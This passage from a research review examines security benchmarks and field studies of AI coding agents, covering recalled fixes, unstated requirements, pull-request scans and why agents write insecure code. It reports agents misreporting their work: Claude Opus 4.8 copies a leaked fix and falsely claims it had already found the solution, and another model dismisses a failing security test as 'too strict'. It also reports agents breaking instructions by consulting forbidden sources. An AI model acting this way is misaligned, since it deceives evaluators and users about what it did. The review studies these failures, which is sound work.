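### Remembered and leaked fixes

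The solutions to a benchmark built on public vulnerabilities are also public. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit of the Agent Security League that confirmed 182 cases in which an agent recovered an existing fix instead of working one out. In 137 of these, the model recalled the fix from its training data, and in six, the agent found a fixed copy of the code in its workspace. In nearly all the others, the agent used the project's history or the web, which the instructions had told agents not to use for this purpose.

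The auditors recognised recall by details that a model was unlikely to produce independently, such as long comments copied word for word, occasional typos, and CVE numbers that the task did not mention. In one task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the agent's patch repeated the official fix's comments about which file types a browser may display and which it must always download.

The leaked copies were complete solutions. In a task from Mako, a Python library for web page templates, the workspace still contained an installed version of the library without the flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 copied the relevant function character for character, including a comment with the original issue number. It wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had already worked out, but the record of its earlier steps contains no such solution.

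The audit changed Claude Opus 4.8's scores considerably:

| Harness | Functional, before and after (%) | Joint, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.7 → 73.7 | 23.5 → 14.5 |
| Cursor | 84.9 → 75.4 | 24.7 → 20.7 |

In Cursor, the model would have ranked first on its uncorrected score, but it ranked fourth after the correction for recall. In Claude Code, the correction lowered its functional score by 9% and its joint score by 38%. Recall probably inflates the joint score more because the published fix is the secure version of the code.

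Part of the change came from corrections to the grading. The League had been counting failed tests without checking which ones had failed. In one task from Pillow, a Python library for images, the grader allowed up to three failures because some functional tests were unreliable. One agent's solution passed even though it failed two tests, one of which was the task's only security test. The old method also denied credit to some secure solutions. GPT-5.5's joint rate in Codex rose by 2.3 points after the audit.

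It is debatable whether a recalled fix should count as a failure. Compagna accepts that human developers also rely on what they have seen before, and a user is better off with a recalled fix than with a new vulnerability. But a recalled fix is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a company's private code, for which no published fix exists. The uncorrected score is too high as an estimate of the agent's performance on such code. The corrected score may be too low, because the agent might have written some of the removed solutions securely without recalling the fix. Or it may still be too high, because the audit could miss fixes that the model recalled but wrote differently.

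Memory can also make agents look less safe. Wu and colleagues had experts examine 20 failed attempts by each of their six models. The experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the vulnerability. The models couldn't do this on a new project because there would be no old version to remember.

Yu and colleagues tested for memorisation by rewriting 40 tasks so that the code looked different but behaved the same. The joint rate changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is reassuring, but a model may still remember which check the fix added. The result also may not apply to the League, where agents write whole features and have more opportunity to reproduce long passages from memory.

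### Requirements that nobody stated

Farinha's main objection is that benchmarks penalise agents for missing requirements they were never given. A model can fail a security test because it cannot write the defence, which he calls a capability failure, or because it was not told the defence was required, which he calls a specification failure. The score does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI made a similar complaint about functional tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

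The usual reply is that a competent programmer should handle untrusted input safely without being asked. People who ask for a program that opens pictures do not specify that a damaged picture must not let an attacker read the computer's memory. The objection and the reply each hold for some tasks.

In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the code needs a bounds check to be secure. The task comes from libheif, a library that reads a common image format. An image in this format can be derived from other images, which the program finds through a list of references. The task description specified that the program should follow the first reference, but not what it should return if the list was empty. The security tests used files with empty lists. Five of the six models wrote code that handled these files safely. GPT-5.6 Sol's code read the first entry without checking that there was one, and the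 program crashed on every such file.

The objection fails in this case because the description allowed almost any result, and a programmer does not need special knowledge of the project to see that a list may be empty.

The objection is stronger for a permission rule that Yu and colleagues tested. OpenEMR, a system for medical records, once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The project has a specific permission for amendments, but it appears only in a different file, and related pages have no check at all. Six models tried to write the missing code three times each, with different information:

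| What the model received | Secure solutions out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The request and the file being edited | 0 |
| The same, plus retrieved code and general security knowledge | 1 |
| The same file, plus the project's own permission rule and related code | 12 |

When the models had only general security knowledge, their code typically checked only that the user was logged in, or required administrator rights, which locked out clinicians who needed access. These failures reflect a missing specification, because a model that sees only one file cannot be expected to guess the right permission. But when the models were given the permission rule, six of the 18 attempts still failed. Four of those six checked the permission only after the program had processed the request, which is a failure of capability.

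Missing an access rule is harder to excuse in a coding agent than in a model that sees a single file, because the agent can search the whole project. A competent programmer would suspect that only some users are allowed to change medical records, and would look for the rule or ask about it.

Other tasks fall between these two. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, can load files from an address a user supplies. The official fix restricts local files to one directory, which the task description did not mention. All six models wrote code that let a user read any file the server could open, including the system's list of accounts. The agents might not have guessed which directory to allow, but they didn't need to know that to see that a remote user should not be able to read the server's private files.

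The objection matters when low scores are used to measure an agent's skill, but not when they are used to measure risk. Code that lets anyone alter a medical record is dangerous even if nobody mentioned permissions. The scores do understate programming skill on tasks where the agent had no way to learn the rule. Only eight of the 145 tasks in CASE-Bench are of this kind, and leaving them out did not change the ranking of Yu and colleagues' methods.

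### Which comparisons survive

The gap between functional and joint pass rates on the same tasks remains despite all these faults. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working solutions, of which 297 failed the security tests. For half of the working solutions to be secure, 92 of those failures, or 31%, would have to be wrong. Measured error rates are far lower. Auditors disagreed with 4.3% of verdicts in CASE-Bench, and von Arx and colleagues found one unsound attack among 71. These figures come from other benchmarks, but experts also reviewed Wu and colleagues' tests. Undetected flaws and remembered fixes would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

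Large differences between models on the same tasks are also fairly reliable. Von Arx and colleagues' attacks were much stricter than BaxBench's but produced the same ranking of models. Memorisation is a bigger threat to such comparisons because it affects some models more than others. The League's audit found 28 cases of memorisation for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and three for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Rankings based on old public vulnerabilities are less trustworthy than those based on newly written tasks. A lead of a few points means little in either kind of ranking.

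Comparisons of one model under two conditions avoid some of these problems, because the same tests grade both. But they can still mislead if a change makes the code stricter and the functional tests fail stricter code, as in Farinha's experiments. Which condition scores better can also depend on how security is tested. Yu and colleagues compared 13 ways of choosing which project code to show a model, and the rankings by static analysis and by exploits agreed only moderately.

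The rise in the League's conditional security rate during 2026 is harder to judge. It is too large to be due to chance, but newer models may have memorized more of the published fixes in ways the audit cannot detect. Testing the same models on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training ended would show how much of the improvement remains without memorized fixes.

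## What is found in agent code from real projects?

Researchers also scan the code that agents contribute to real projects, because security benchmarks can't measure how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work. Their results conflict. In popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025, agents' pull requests contained suspicious code less often than people's. In coding sessions recorded in 2026, code written almost entirely by agents had nearly four times as many security warnings per line as code people wrote themselves.

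### The AIDev dataset

Several of these studies use a dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It lists 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories up to 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. The dataset also includes the code changes and reviewers' comments for this subset. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 43% of the pull requests in the subset add features, 24% fix bugs and 12% change documentation.

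*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists three kinds of traces that identify agents in the dataset: bot accounts, labels that the agent's platform attaches, and details stored with each commit. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, give the markers they used to check the repositories. Codex, Copilot and Cursor start their branch names with their own names, Devin posts from its own account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the description.

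AIDev therefore misses agents that leave no trace, as well as code that developers commit without a pull request. If a developer submits an agent's code under their own name and deletes the marker, researchers may count it as human work. The dataset contains no private code, and it ends before the release of any 2026 model. Codex opened 21,799 of the subset's pull requests, or 65%, and Claude Code only 459, so an average over "agents" in this dataset mostly reflects Codex in the summer of 2025.

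### Suspicious patterns in agents' pull requests

Many of the scans count "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk but don't prove that an attacker could exploit it. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) used a language model as a judge and manual analysis to look for smells in 16,112 file changes from 4,022 AIDev pull requests. They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests.

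Most of these smells (82.3%) concern supply-chain integrity rather than the program's own logic. A project has supply-chain integrity when its developers can be sure that the outside components it uses are the ones they chose. A typical weakness is a build file that fetches the newest version of a component instead of a fixed one.

Hardcoded credentials, such as passwords and access keys, made up 99.6% of the smells that Sakib and colleagues rated critical. But people had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked secrets, and checks before merging missed 81.1% of them. An agent's pull request can include commits by the people working with it, so the agent did not always introduce the smells found there.

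Other studies report much lower rates. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran the static analyser Semgrep on 675 security-related agent pull requests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) compared the number of vulnerabilities in each project before and after "silent" pull requests, which attract no discussion. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched added lines for text patterns that match eight types of weakness.

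| Study | Agent pull requests | What counts as a finding | Share with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | 4,022 from AIDev | A smell, according to a language model | 38.9% |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | 675 about security | A new Semgrep warning | 15.4% |
| Kraishan | 7,708 in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript | A match for one of eight types of weakness | 2.9% |
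| *The Quiet Contributions* | Silent pull requests | A net rise or fall in vulnerabilities | 1.5% |

The percentages range from 1.5% to 38.9% largely because the studies count different things. Kraishan's patterns do not cover supply-chain problems, and a net count shows no change when a pull request removes one vulnerability and adds another. None of these percentages measures the rate at which agents write insecure code. They are more useful when a study applies the same method to human code, but only Kraishan, of the four studies, reports doing so.

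### Five agents and a human baseline

Kraishan's study, published in September 2026, compares the 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 by people. The human pull requests come from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025, and from 810 repositories that also received agent pull requests. The static analysis covers the 8,933 pull requests with code in the three languages, about 1.35 million added lines.

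At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The odds ratio is 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents were less likely than people to write credentials into the code (0.9% of pull requests against 2.2%) or to use commands such as `eval`, which run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%).

The agents differed more from one another than from people. Cursor had smells in 1.6% of its pull requests, Codex in 2.5% and Claude Code in 9.5%. Claude Code's figure comes from 241 pull requests, about 23 of which had a smell. Its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people and 61 to 96 for the other agents.

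Size matters because each added line is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that one line in 5,000 contains a smell, whoever writes it. The chance that a pull request of L lines contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/5000)ᴸ

which is about 1% for 52 lines and 9% for 495. Two equally careful authors would then look very different if one of them submitted larger changes.

Kraishan tries to correct for this by comparing smells per 100 added lines, but the statistic used, Cliff's delta, barely does so. It takes every pair of one agent pull request and one human one, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the human one has the higher density from the share in which the agent one does. More than 90% of the pull requests in every group have no smells, so most pairs are tied at zero. In nearly all the rest, only one pull request has a smell, so it has the higher density whatever its size.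 Delta is therefore close to the difference between the groups' shares of pull requests with a smell. For Claude Code, that difference is 9.5% − 4.6% = 4.9 points, and the reported delta is 0.05.

In a separate, more informative check, Kraishan sorted pull requests into five groups by size. Agents and people did not differ in the four groups of smaller pull requests, and agents had slightly fewer smells in the group of the largest. This is evidence against the idea that agents' ordinary pull requests were full of obvious flaws, but it doesn't show that agents were more careful than people, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the riskier ones for themselves.

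### Reverts and follow-up work

Code can also cause trouble after it is merged, so Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. One measure was how often a later commit reverted, or undid, a change:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
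| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. The pooled revert rate for the five agents is 7.7%, well below the human rate. Without Codex, it is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

Codex's low rate may reflect the repositories it worked in more than the quality of its code. The 810 repositories that supplied the human sample contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, but the table includes more than 23,000 merged agent pull requests. Most of these must therefore come from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison. A project whose only maintainer merges everything an agent writes may also rarely revert anything.

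The measure is rough. Kraishan looked for commits that had revert-like messages and touched the file each pull request had changed most. Such a commit may have undone somebody else's change to the same file, which would inflate the rates for files that change often. The measure would also miss cases where a developer rewrote the code without calling it a revert.

The other measure was follow-up work:

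churn = 100 × later commits to the most-changed file / lines changed in the pull request

No agent had higher churn than people. Claude Code's median was 0.5, against 5.3 for people, but the formula gives large pull requests lower scores. Two later commits give a churn of 3.8 for a pull request of 52 lines and 0.4 for one of 495. The raw number of later commits is a better guide, and it was lower than the human level for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and slightly higher for Codex. Kraishan concludes that the surge of rework some people had predicted did not appear, at least within 90 days and in popular projects.

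Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about bugs in general. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones in popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Neither study provides much evidence about security holes, which often take far longer than 90 days to be found.

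### Coding sessions recorded line by line

The strongest evidence against agents comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The repositories' developers had installed a tool that records what the agent does and which lines of each commit it wrote. This avoids some of AIDev's problems because the tool attributes code line by line and doesn't depend on a pull request.

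The researchers ran Semgrep on each repository before and after every commit and counted the new findings in the changed files. They then sorted the code by how much of it the agent had written. They call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
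|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Almost only the agent | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about one finding per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 8,300 for human-only commits. Code that people and agents wrote together had a rate close to that of human-only commits. This may be because people who help write the code notice more mistakes. The projects may also differ, since people who leave everything to an agent may be building prototypes or small web applications, where warnings are more common.

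The paper's overall rate of 0.13 raises a further doubt. If it is the average over all added lines, and v is the share of those lines that came from vibe coding, then even if all other lines were human-only,

0.47v + 0.12(1 − v) = 0.13

which gives v = 0.03. Allowing for rounding, v could be at most about 6%. So vibe coding made up 41% of the sessions but only a few per cent of the added lines, and commits in the other sessions must have been much larger. Very large commits often contain files that a program generated or that someone copied from elsewhere. If many of the human-only lines were of this kind, they would lower the human rate without showing that people write safer code. The gap may be real, but its size depends on what those large commits contain.

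Baumann and colleagues also caution that developers who agree to publish their sessions are early adopters and may not be typical. About 69% of their data comes from Claude Code, which is hardly represented in AIDev. The two datasets also differ in period and type of user, and any of these differences could explain their opposite results.

### Scanning patches for SWE-bench issues

SWE-bench allows a more controlled comparison, because a developer and several AI systems have tried to resolve the same issue. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) scanned the resulting patches for newly introduced vulnerabilities. They ran three static analysers, kept a file only if at least two raised a new warning in it, and inspected the remaining warnings by hand.

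Their largest experiment used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, on 21,294 issues, including SWE-bench's training set. It worked without tools but received the exact files that the developers had changed. The researchers confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities in Llama's patches, affecting 131 issues, and 12 in the developers' patches. That is 0.6% of the issues against 0.06%. The other systems attempted only the 2,294 issues of the benchmark's test set:

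| Source of the patches | Issues with a new vulnerability | New vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without tools | 3 | 3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3, without tools | 8 | 9 |
| OpenHands | 11 | 44 |

HoneyComb and AutoCodeRover are agents built to repair bugs. Their results, like those of SWE-agent and GPT-5.4 nano, are too close to the developers' for these small numbers to show a difference. OpenHands differs more, with 44 vulnerabilities, but 35 of them come from three issues. For one of those issues, it produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines.

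Another OpenHands patch was for Django, where checking a form could crash because the program put a sorting instruction in the wrong part of a database query. The developers fixed this by removing the sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the query as text. It safely passed the users' values separately, but inserted the column names straight into the text, so an attacker who controlled those names could change the query. Applications usually choose column names themselves, but Sajadi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could control any input to a function. Some of the confirmed vulnerabilities would therefore be hard to exploit in practice.

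Vulnerable patches tended to change more files. Llama 3.3's vulnerable patches changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches, although the vulnerable ones contained fewer lines of generated code. The method may explain part of this pattern, because the analysers have more chances to flag the same file when a patch changes more files.

The comparison favours the developers in at least two ways. Their patches are final versions that the project has reviewed, while the AI patches are first drafts. The agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, and a project would have rejected many of the patches that failed to resolve theirs. The rule that two analysers must agree may also have hidden some human mistakes. When the researchers checked 60 discarded warnings, they found six that pointed to insecure code, four of them in developers' patches.

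OpenHands and AutoCodeRover also used an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and GPT-5.4 nano is a small one. The study shows that an AI system can add a vulnerability while fixing an unrelated bug, but not how often the leading agents of late 2026 do so. It also suggests that detectable cases are rare, occurring in under 1% of issues for every system. The rates in SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark are much higher because those benchmarks use risky tasks and test the code with attacks.

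### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

Another approach starts from vulnerabilities that people have already found. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from a security laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, looks for CVEs and similar public advisories in which an AI tool wrote the vulnerable code. The Vibe Security Radar method has four main steps:

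1. It finds the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. It uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw.
3. It checks that commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author.
4. A language model examines the fix and the suspected commit, and judges whether the AI-written change caused the vulnerability.

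By 24 March 2026, the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, including 43 of high or critical severity. One was in OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent. OpenClaw could restrict who sent it messages through the chat service Feishu, but it accepted a sender's display name as proof of identity, so anyone could get through by changing their display name to match an entry on the approved list.

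Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound" because many AI-written changes carry no signature. The tracker also needs a public fix, and it had one for only 24% (about 11,000) of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. It misses vulnerabilities in private code and those that nobody has found. The count isn't strictly a lower bound, since `git blame` can point to the wrong commit and the language model can misjudge a case, but the omissions are probably much larger than these errors. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026), the researcher Hanqing Zhao says that Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures. The count therefore doesn't show which tool is safest.

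Even a complete count would not show whether AI code is more dangerous, because it has no denominator. Suppose that AI tools caused 100 of 1,000 known vulnerabilities. If they had written 5% of the code, their code would have about twice as many vulnerabilities per line as human code:

(100 / 5) / (900 / 95) = 2.1

If they had written 20% of the code, it would have fewer than half as many:

(100 / 20) / (900 / 80) = 0.44

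Nobody knows the true share for the projects in the advisory databases, which also makes the trend hard to interpret. Georgia Tech counted about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Agents also wrote more code during that time, and more of it may have carried a signature, so the increase may not mean that agents became more error-prone.

CVE counts also change with how much people search for flaws. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. June's total was more than three times the monthly record set before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and July's was about five times that record. Such a rapid increase reflects better tools for finding old flaws more than a sudden decline in the quality of new code. These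 tools would also raise any count of AI-linked CVEs from this period.

### Whether agents do worse than people

Field studies have not shown that agents write less secure code than people on the same ordinary work. Developers choose what to delegate, which can make agents look safer than they are. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a classifier to identify AI-written code in 1,000 leading GitHub repositories. It found such code mostly in tests, documentation and routine glue code, while people wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. Some types of weakness were still more common in the AI-written code, and nearly identical insecure snippets appeared in unrelated projects.

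Code labeled as human-written in these comparisons may also include AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers mix AI-written and human-written lines and often don't mark which is which. Such mislabeling would make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the real one, whichever group is better.

Scans of merged code also measure the combined work of the agent and the people who guided it and checked its work. They are therefore useful for judging how safe a project is, but give little evidence of what an agent would do alone. The scans mainly find dangerous commands and exposed credentials. A missing permission check leaves no suspicious text to find, and such omissions cause many of the failures in the security benchmarks. Agents can therefore have low smell rates in ordinary pull requests and still fail often on security-sensitive tasks.

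For a direct answer, researchers would have to randomly assign the same new tasks to agents and programmers, review both sets of patches in the same way, and then attack the resulting code. None of these studies does that. The field data best support the narrower claim that in popular open-source projects in 2025, agents' merged changes were not noticeably worse than people's, and that in 2026 the most worrying signs came from code that an agent wrote almost alone.

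## Why do agents write code that works but is not secure?

The best-supported explanation is that agents, when reading a project's code before writing their own, often miss its safeguards and copy its flaws. Many tasks also depend on a security rule that is not in the request. Agents may also repeat vulnerable code from their training data, or their training may reward working code whether or not it is secure, but the evidence for these two explanations is weaker.

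### Choosing which code to show a model

Most large projects do not fit into a model's context, the text it can process at once, so a coding tool must choose which parts to show the model. Yu and colleagues used CASE-Bench to measure how this choice affects security. They kept the task, instructions and tests the same and changed only the project code that the model received. Six models attempted each of the 145 tasks three times under each of 13 selection methods and six comparison conditions, producing 49,590 solutions.

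Eleven of the methods retrieve code that should help the new code work, such as similar passages or the definitions of functions it may need. The other two retrieve security information. CodeGuarder adds general knowledge from vulnerability databases. Source-sink slicing traces untrusted data through the project to the sensitive operation it reaches, and collects the checks along that path.

| What the model received with the request | Functional (%) | Joint (%) |
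|---|---|---|
| Only the file being edited | 56.9 | 12.6 |
| That file and about 118,000 tokens of project code | 60.9 | 12.1 |
| That file and code from the method with the best functional rate | 65.1 | 14.9 |
| That file and code that Claude Code's search selected | 63.8 | 16.3 |
| That file, retrieved code and general security knowledge (CodeGuarder) | 58.8 | 16.8 |
| That file and the path of untrusted data (source-sink slicing) | 61.2 | 18.1 |
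| That file and the safeguards and data path that experts had marked | 62.3 | 24.8 |

The eleven function-oriented methods raised the functional pass rate by up to 8.2 percentage points, but they raised the joint rate, which counts only solutions that are both functional and secure, by at most 3.7. None of the joint gains was statistically significant, though gains below about 5.6 points could easily have gone undetected in the experiment. For the method with the best functional rate, 5.9 of the 8.2 extra points came from solutions that worked but failed against the exploit.

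Source-sink slicing raised the joint rate by 5.5 points, 45% of the 12.2 points that the experts' selection added. But even with the experts' selection, 60% of working solutions were vulnerable, so poor selection of code explains only part of the problem.

The permission task from OpenEMR, a medical-records system, shows why methods that look for similar code can fail. The missing code resembles the pages with no permission check more than the file with the permission rule, so similarity searches favoured the unchecked pages. None of the eleven methods led to more than three secure solutions in 18 attempts. Claude Code's search found the file but ranked it below the unchecked pages. Source-sink slicing followed the request from the web form to the database, found the rule on the way, and led to six secure solutions.

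Similar code in the context can also make an agent's code more secure by chance. In the task of reading a GIF's size, GPT-5.4 wrote vulnerable code in every run when its context lacked a check for zero. When the context included another image reader with such a check, the model copied the check and wrote secure code in every run.

### Removing safeguards and adding bad examples

Yu and colleagues then edited the context one element at a time, using three of the models. They started from the experts' selection and removed one kind of safeguard:

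| Safeguard removed | Fall in joint rate (points) |
|---|---|
| A safe function that the project provides | 8.1 |
| Code that validates input | 6.7 |
| The rule about what is allowed | 5.2 |
| What the code's callers must guarantee | 3.9 |

The number of secure solutions fell by nearly the same amount when irrelevant code of equal length replaced the removed safeguards, so the shorter context was not the cause. Between 56% and 62% of the lost secure solutions still worked but became exploitable. The rest stopped working, so the safeguards also carried some information needed to make the code work.

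For 74 tasks, the project contained another piece of code with the same weakness. Adding one such example to the context raised the share of working but exploitable solutions by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still there. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 percentage points.

Larger contexts do not solve the problem, possibly because they are more likely to include insecure examples. With one method that retrieves similar code, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure peaked at 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of context and fell to 14.6% with 32,000. Over that range, the share of contexts with an insecure example grew from 41% to 90%.

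*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found a larger effect in agents that explore the project themselves. The study used 20 pairs of tasks made from five C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check in only one of them. For all five agents, the share of solutions that compiled and survived a known crashing input was lower when the similar code lacked the check. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%.

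The researchers chose tasks where the project contained similar code, so the effect on a typical task is probably smaller. They also counted a solution as functional if the project compiled, without testing what the code did.

In a second experiment, agents built 96 web services in a folder that already held up to five unrelated services. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing services lowered the joint rate by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. When the existing services had types of flaws that did not apply to the new service, the joint rate changed little and in no consistent direction. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than becoming less careful in general around insecure code.

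A 2025 survey of AI coding tools, also titled *SoK*, reports contrary evidence from an experiment with 200 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Models given the repaired code did not reproduce fewer vulnerabilities than models given the vulnerable code. The experiment may have found no benefit because it used isolated functions.

### Agents can often recognise the flaw afterwards

A lack of knowledge explains only some of these failures. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable solutions by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked the agent that wrote each one whether its code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In separate copies of the conversations, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and 76.5% of the answers cited code elsewhere in the project with a similar flaw.

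An agent's explanation of its choices is weak evidence on its own, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison. The 69.9% figure probably overstates how much the agents noticed while writing the code, because asking agents about bugs prompts them to look for bugs. The agents rarely volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

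Agents may find it harder to predict a security risk before they write the code. Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet pick the relevant weaknesses from a list of 79 types before each task, and it picked about seven each time. In tasks where its code then worked but was vulnerable, it had missed 44% of the weaknesses involved.

### What agents search for

Yu and colleagues also recorded what agents looked at in 1,305 runs of CASE-Bench. They tested SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents read 16 to 26 times as much project code as the selection methods supplied, but saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks where the project contained an insecure example, they saw that example in 43% to 51% of runs.

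The agents' searches help explain why they write code that works but is not secure. Of their queries, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. The agents' functional rate was 2.7 to 7.1 points higher than that of the best selection method for the same model, but their joint rate, which counts code that is both functional and secure, differed by only −1.3 to +0.5 points.

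| What happened in the run | Joint rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent never saw the safeguard | 12.7 |
| The agent saw it but did not use it | 15.8 |
| The agent saw it and used it | 34.5 |

Of the runs in which the agent saw the safeguard, 41% did not use it. The comparisons were not randomised, so agents may have found and used safeguards more often on easier tasks. About two-thirds of the runs in the last row, in which the agent did use the safeguard, still failed. A run could fail because the agent called the right check too late or because the code failed a functional test.

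The models in this study are also about a year behind the leading ones. In its solution to the Home Assistant task, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that static files bypass the login check, which suggests that newer agents sometimes find what they need to write secure code.

### Security rules that the specification leaves out

Some weaknesses are much harder for agents to avoid than others. Wu and colleagues sorted the 150 vulnerabilities in the Last Secure Code Benchmark into eight families and pooled the results of all six models:

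| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Functional (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| File paths and uploads | 24 | 89.4 | 24.3 |
| Injection of commands or code | 40 | 86.4 | 23.9 |
| Turning untrusted data into program objects | 7 | 96.8 | 19.0 |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7 | 18.3 |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4 | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7 | 2.4 |
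| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2 | 0.7 |

Memory safety has the lowest functional rate and the highest joint rate. Wu and colleagues explain that its defences, such as checking that a list is not empty, are part of writing the code well. To prevent information exposure or server-side request forgery, an agent has to know which data the program must withhold or which addresses it must not contact, and the specification states neither.

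A task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, shows how little code such a rule can require. The agent had to write a nine-line structure that holds a key and its password. Each field has labels that determine whether it appears when the tool prints its settings, and the specification left the agent to choose some of them. All six models copied the style of the neighbouring structures, so the password appeared in reports that users of the tool publish. The official fix changes only the labels. Claude Fable 5 ran the finished program and reported that the password field was meant to appear in the output.

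Unstated rules explain only part of the variation in the table. The specification also leaves out rules about who may do what, yet agents secured 18.3% of the access-control tasks. Within the injection family, the joint rate was 34.7% for operating-system commands but 4.9% for code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code. The two lowest rates are based on only 15 vulnerabilities. The six models failed almost completely on these, but a different selection could give quite different percentages.

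### Remembered code and other failure patterns

The experts who reviewed failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found a different pattern for each model:

| Model | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Reproduced the project's original code, with its flaw |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Did the same, and sometimes loosened a strict check |
| Kimi K3 | Did only what the specification spelled out |
| GLM-5.3 | Allowed an action by default when the specification was ambiguous |
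| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Left out basic defences and blamed the environment for failed builds |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Wrote programs that froze or ran too slowly |

When Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes left the problem unfixed on the grounds that "the test is too strict". The table is based on expert judgement of a small sample, but it suggests that no single cause explains all the models' failures.

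The patterns for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that these models recall code from their training data. If that data includes a project's code, it may include the vulnerable version, which was often public for years before the fix.

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess et al., 2026) tested how exposure to faulty code in training affects small models with searchable training data. The researchers took 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects, gave each model the code before the faulty line, and had it generate five continuations. The models reproduced the faulty line more often than the corrected one, even when neither version was in the training data, and especially when only the faulty version was. Exposure therefore adds to a tendency that exists without it, perhaps because these mistakes are easy to make at that point in the code. The study covers ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities,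 and models far smaller than those in current agents.

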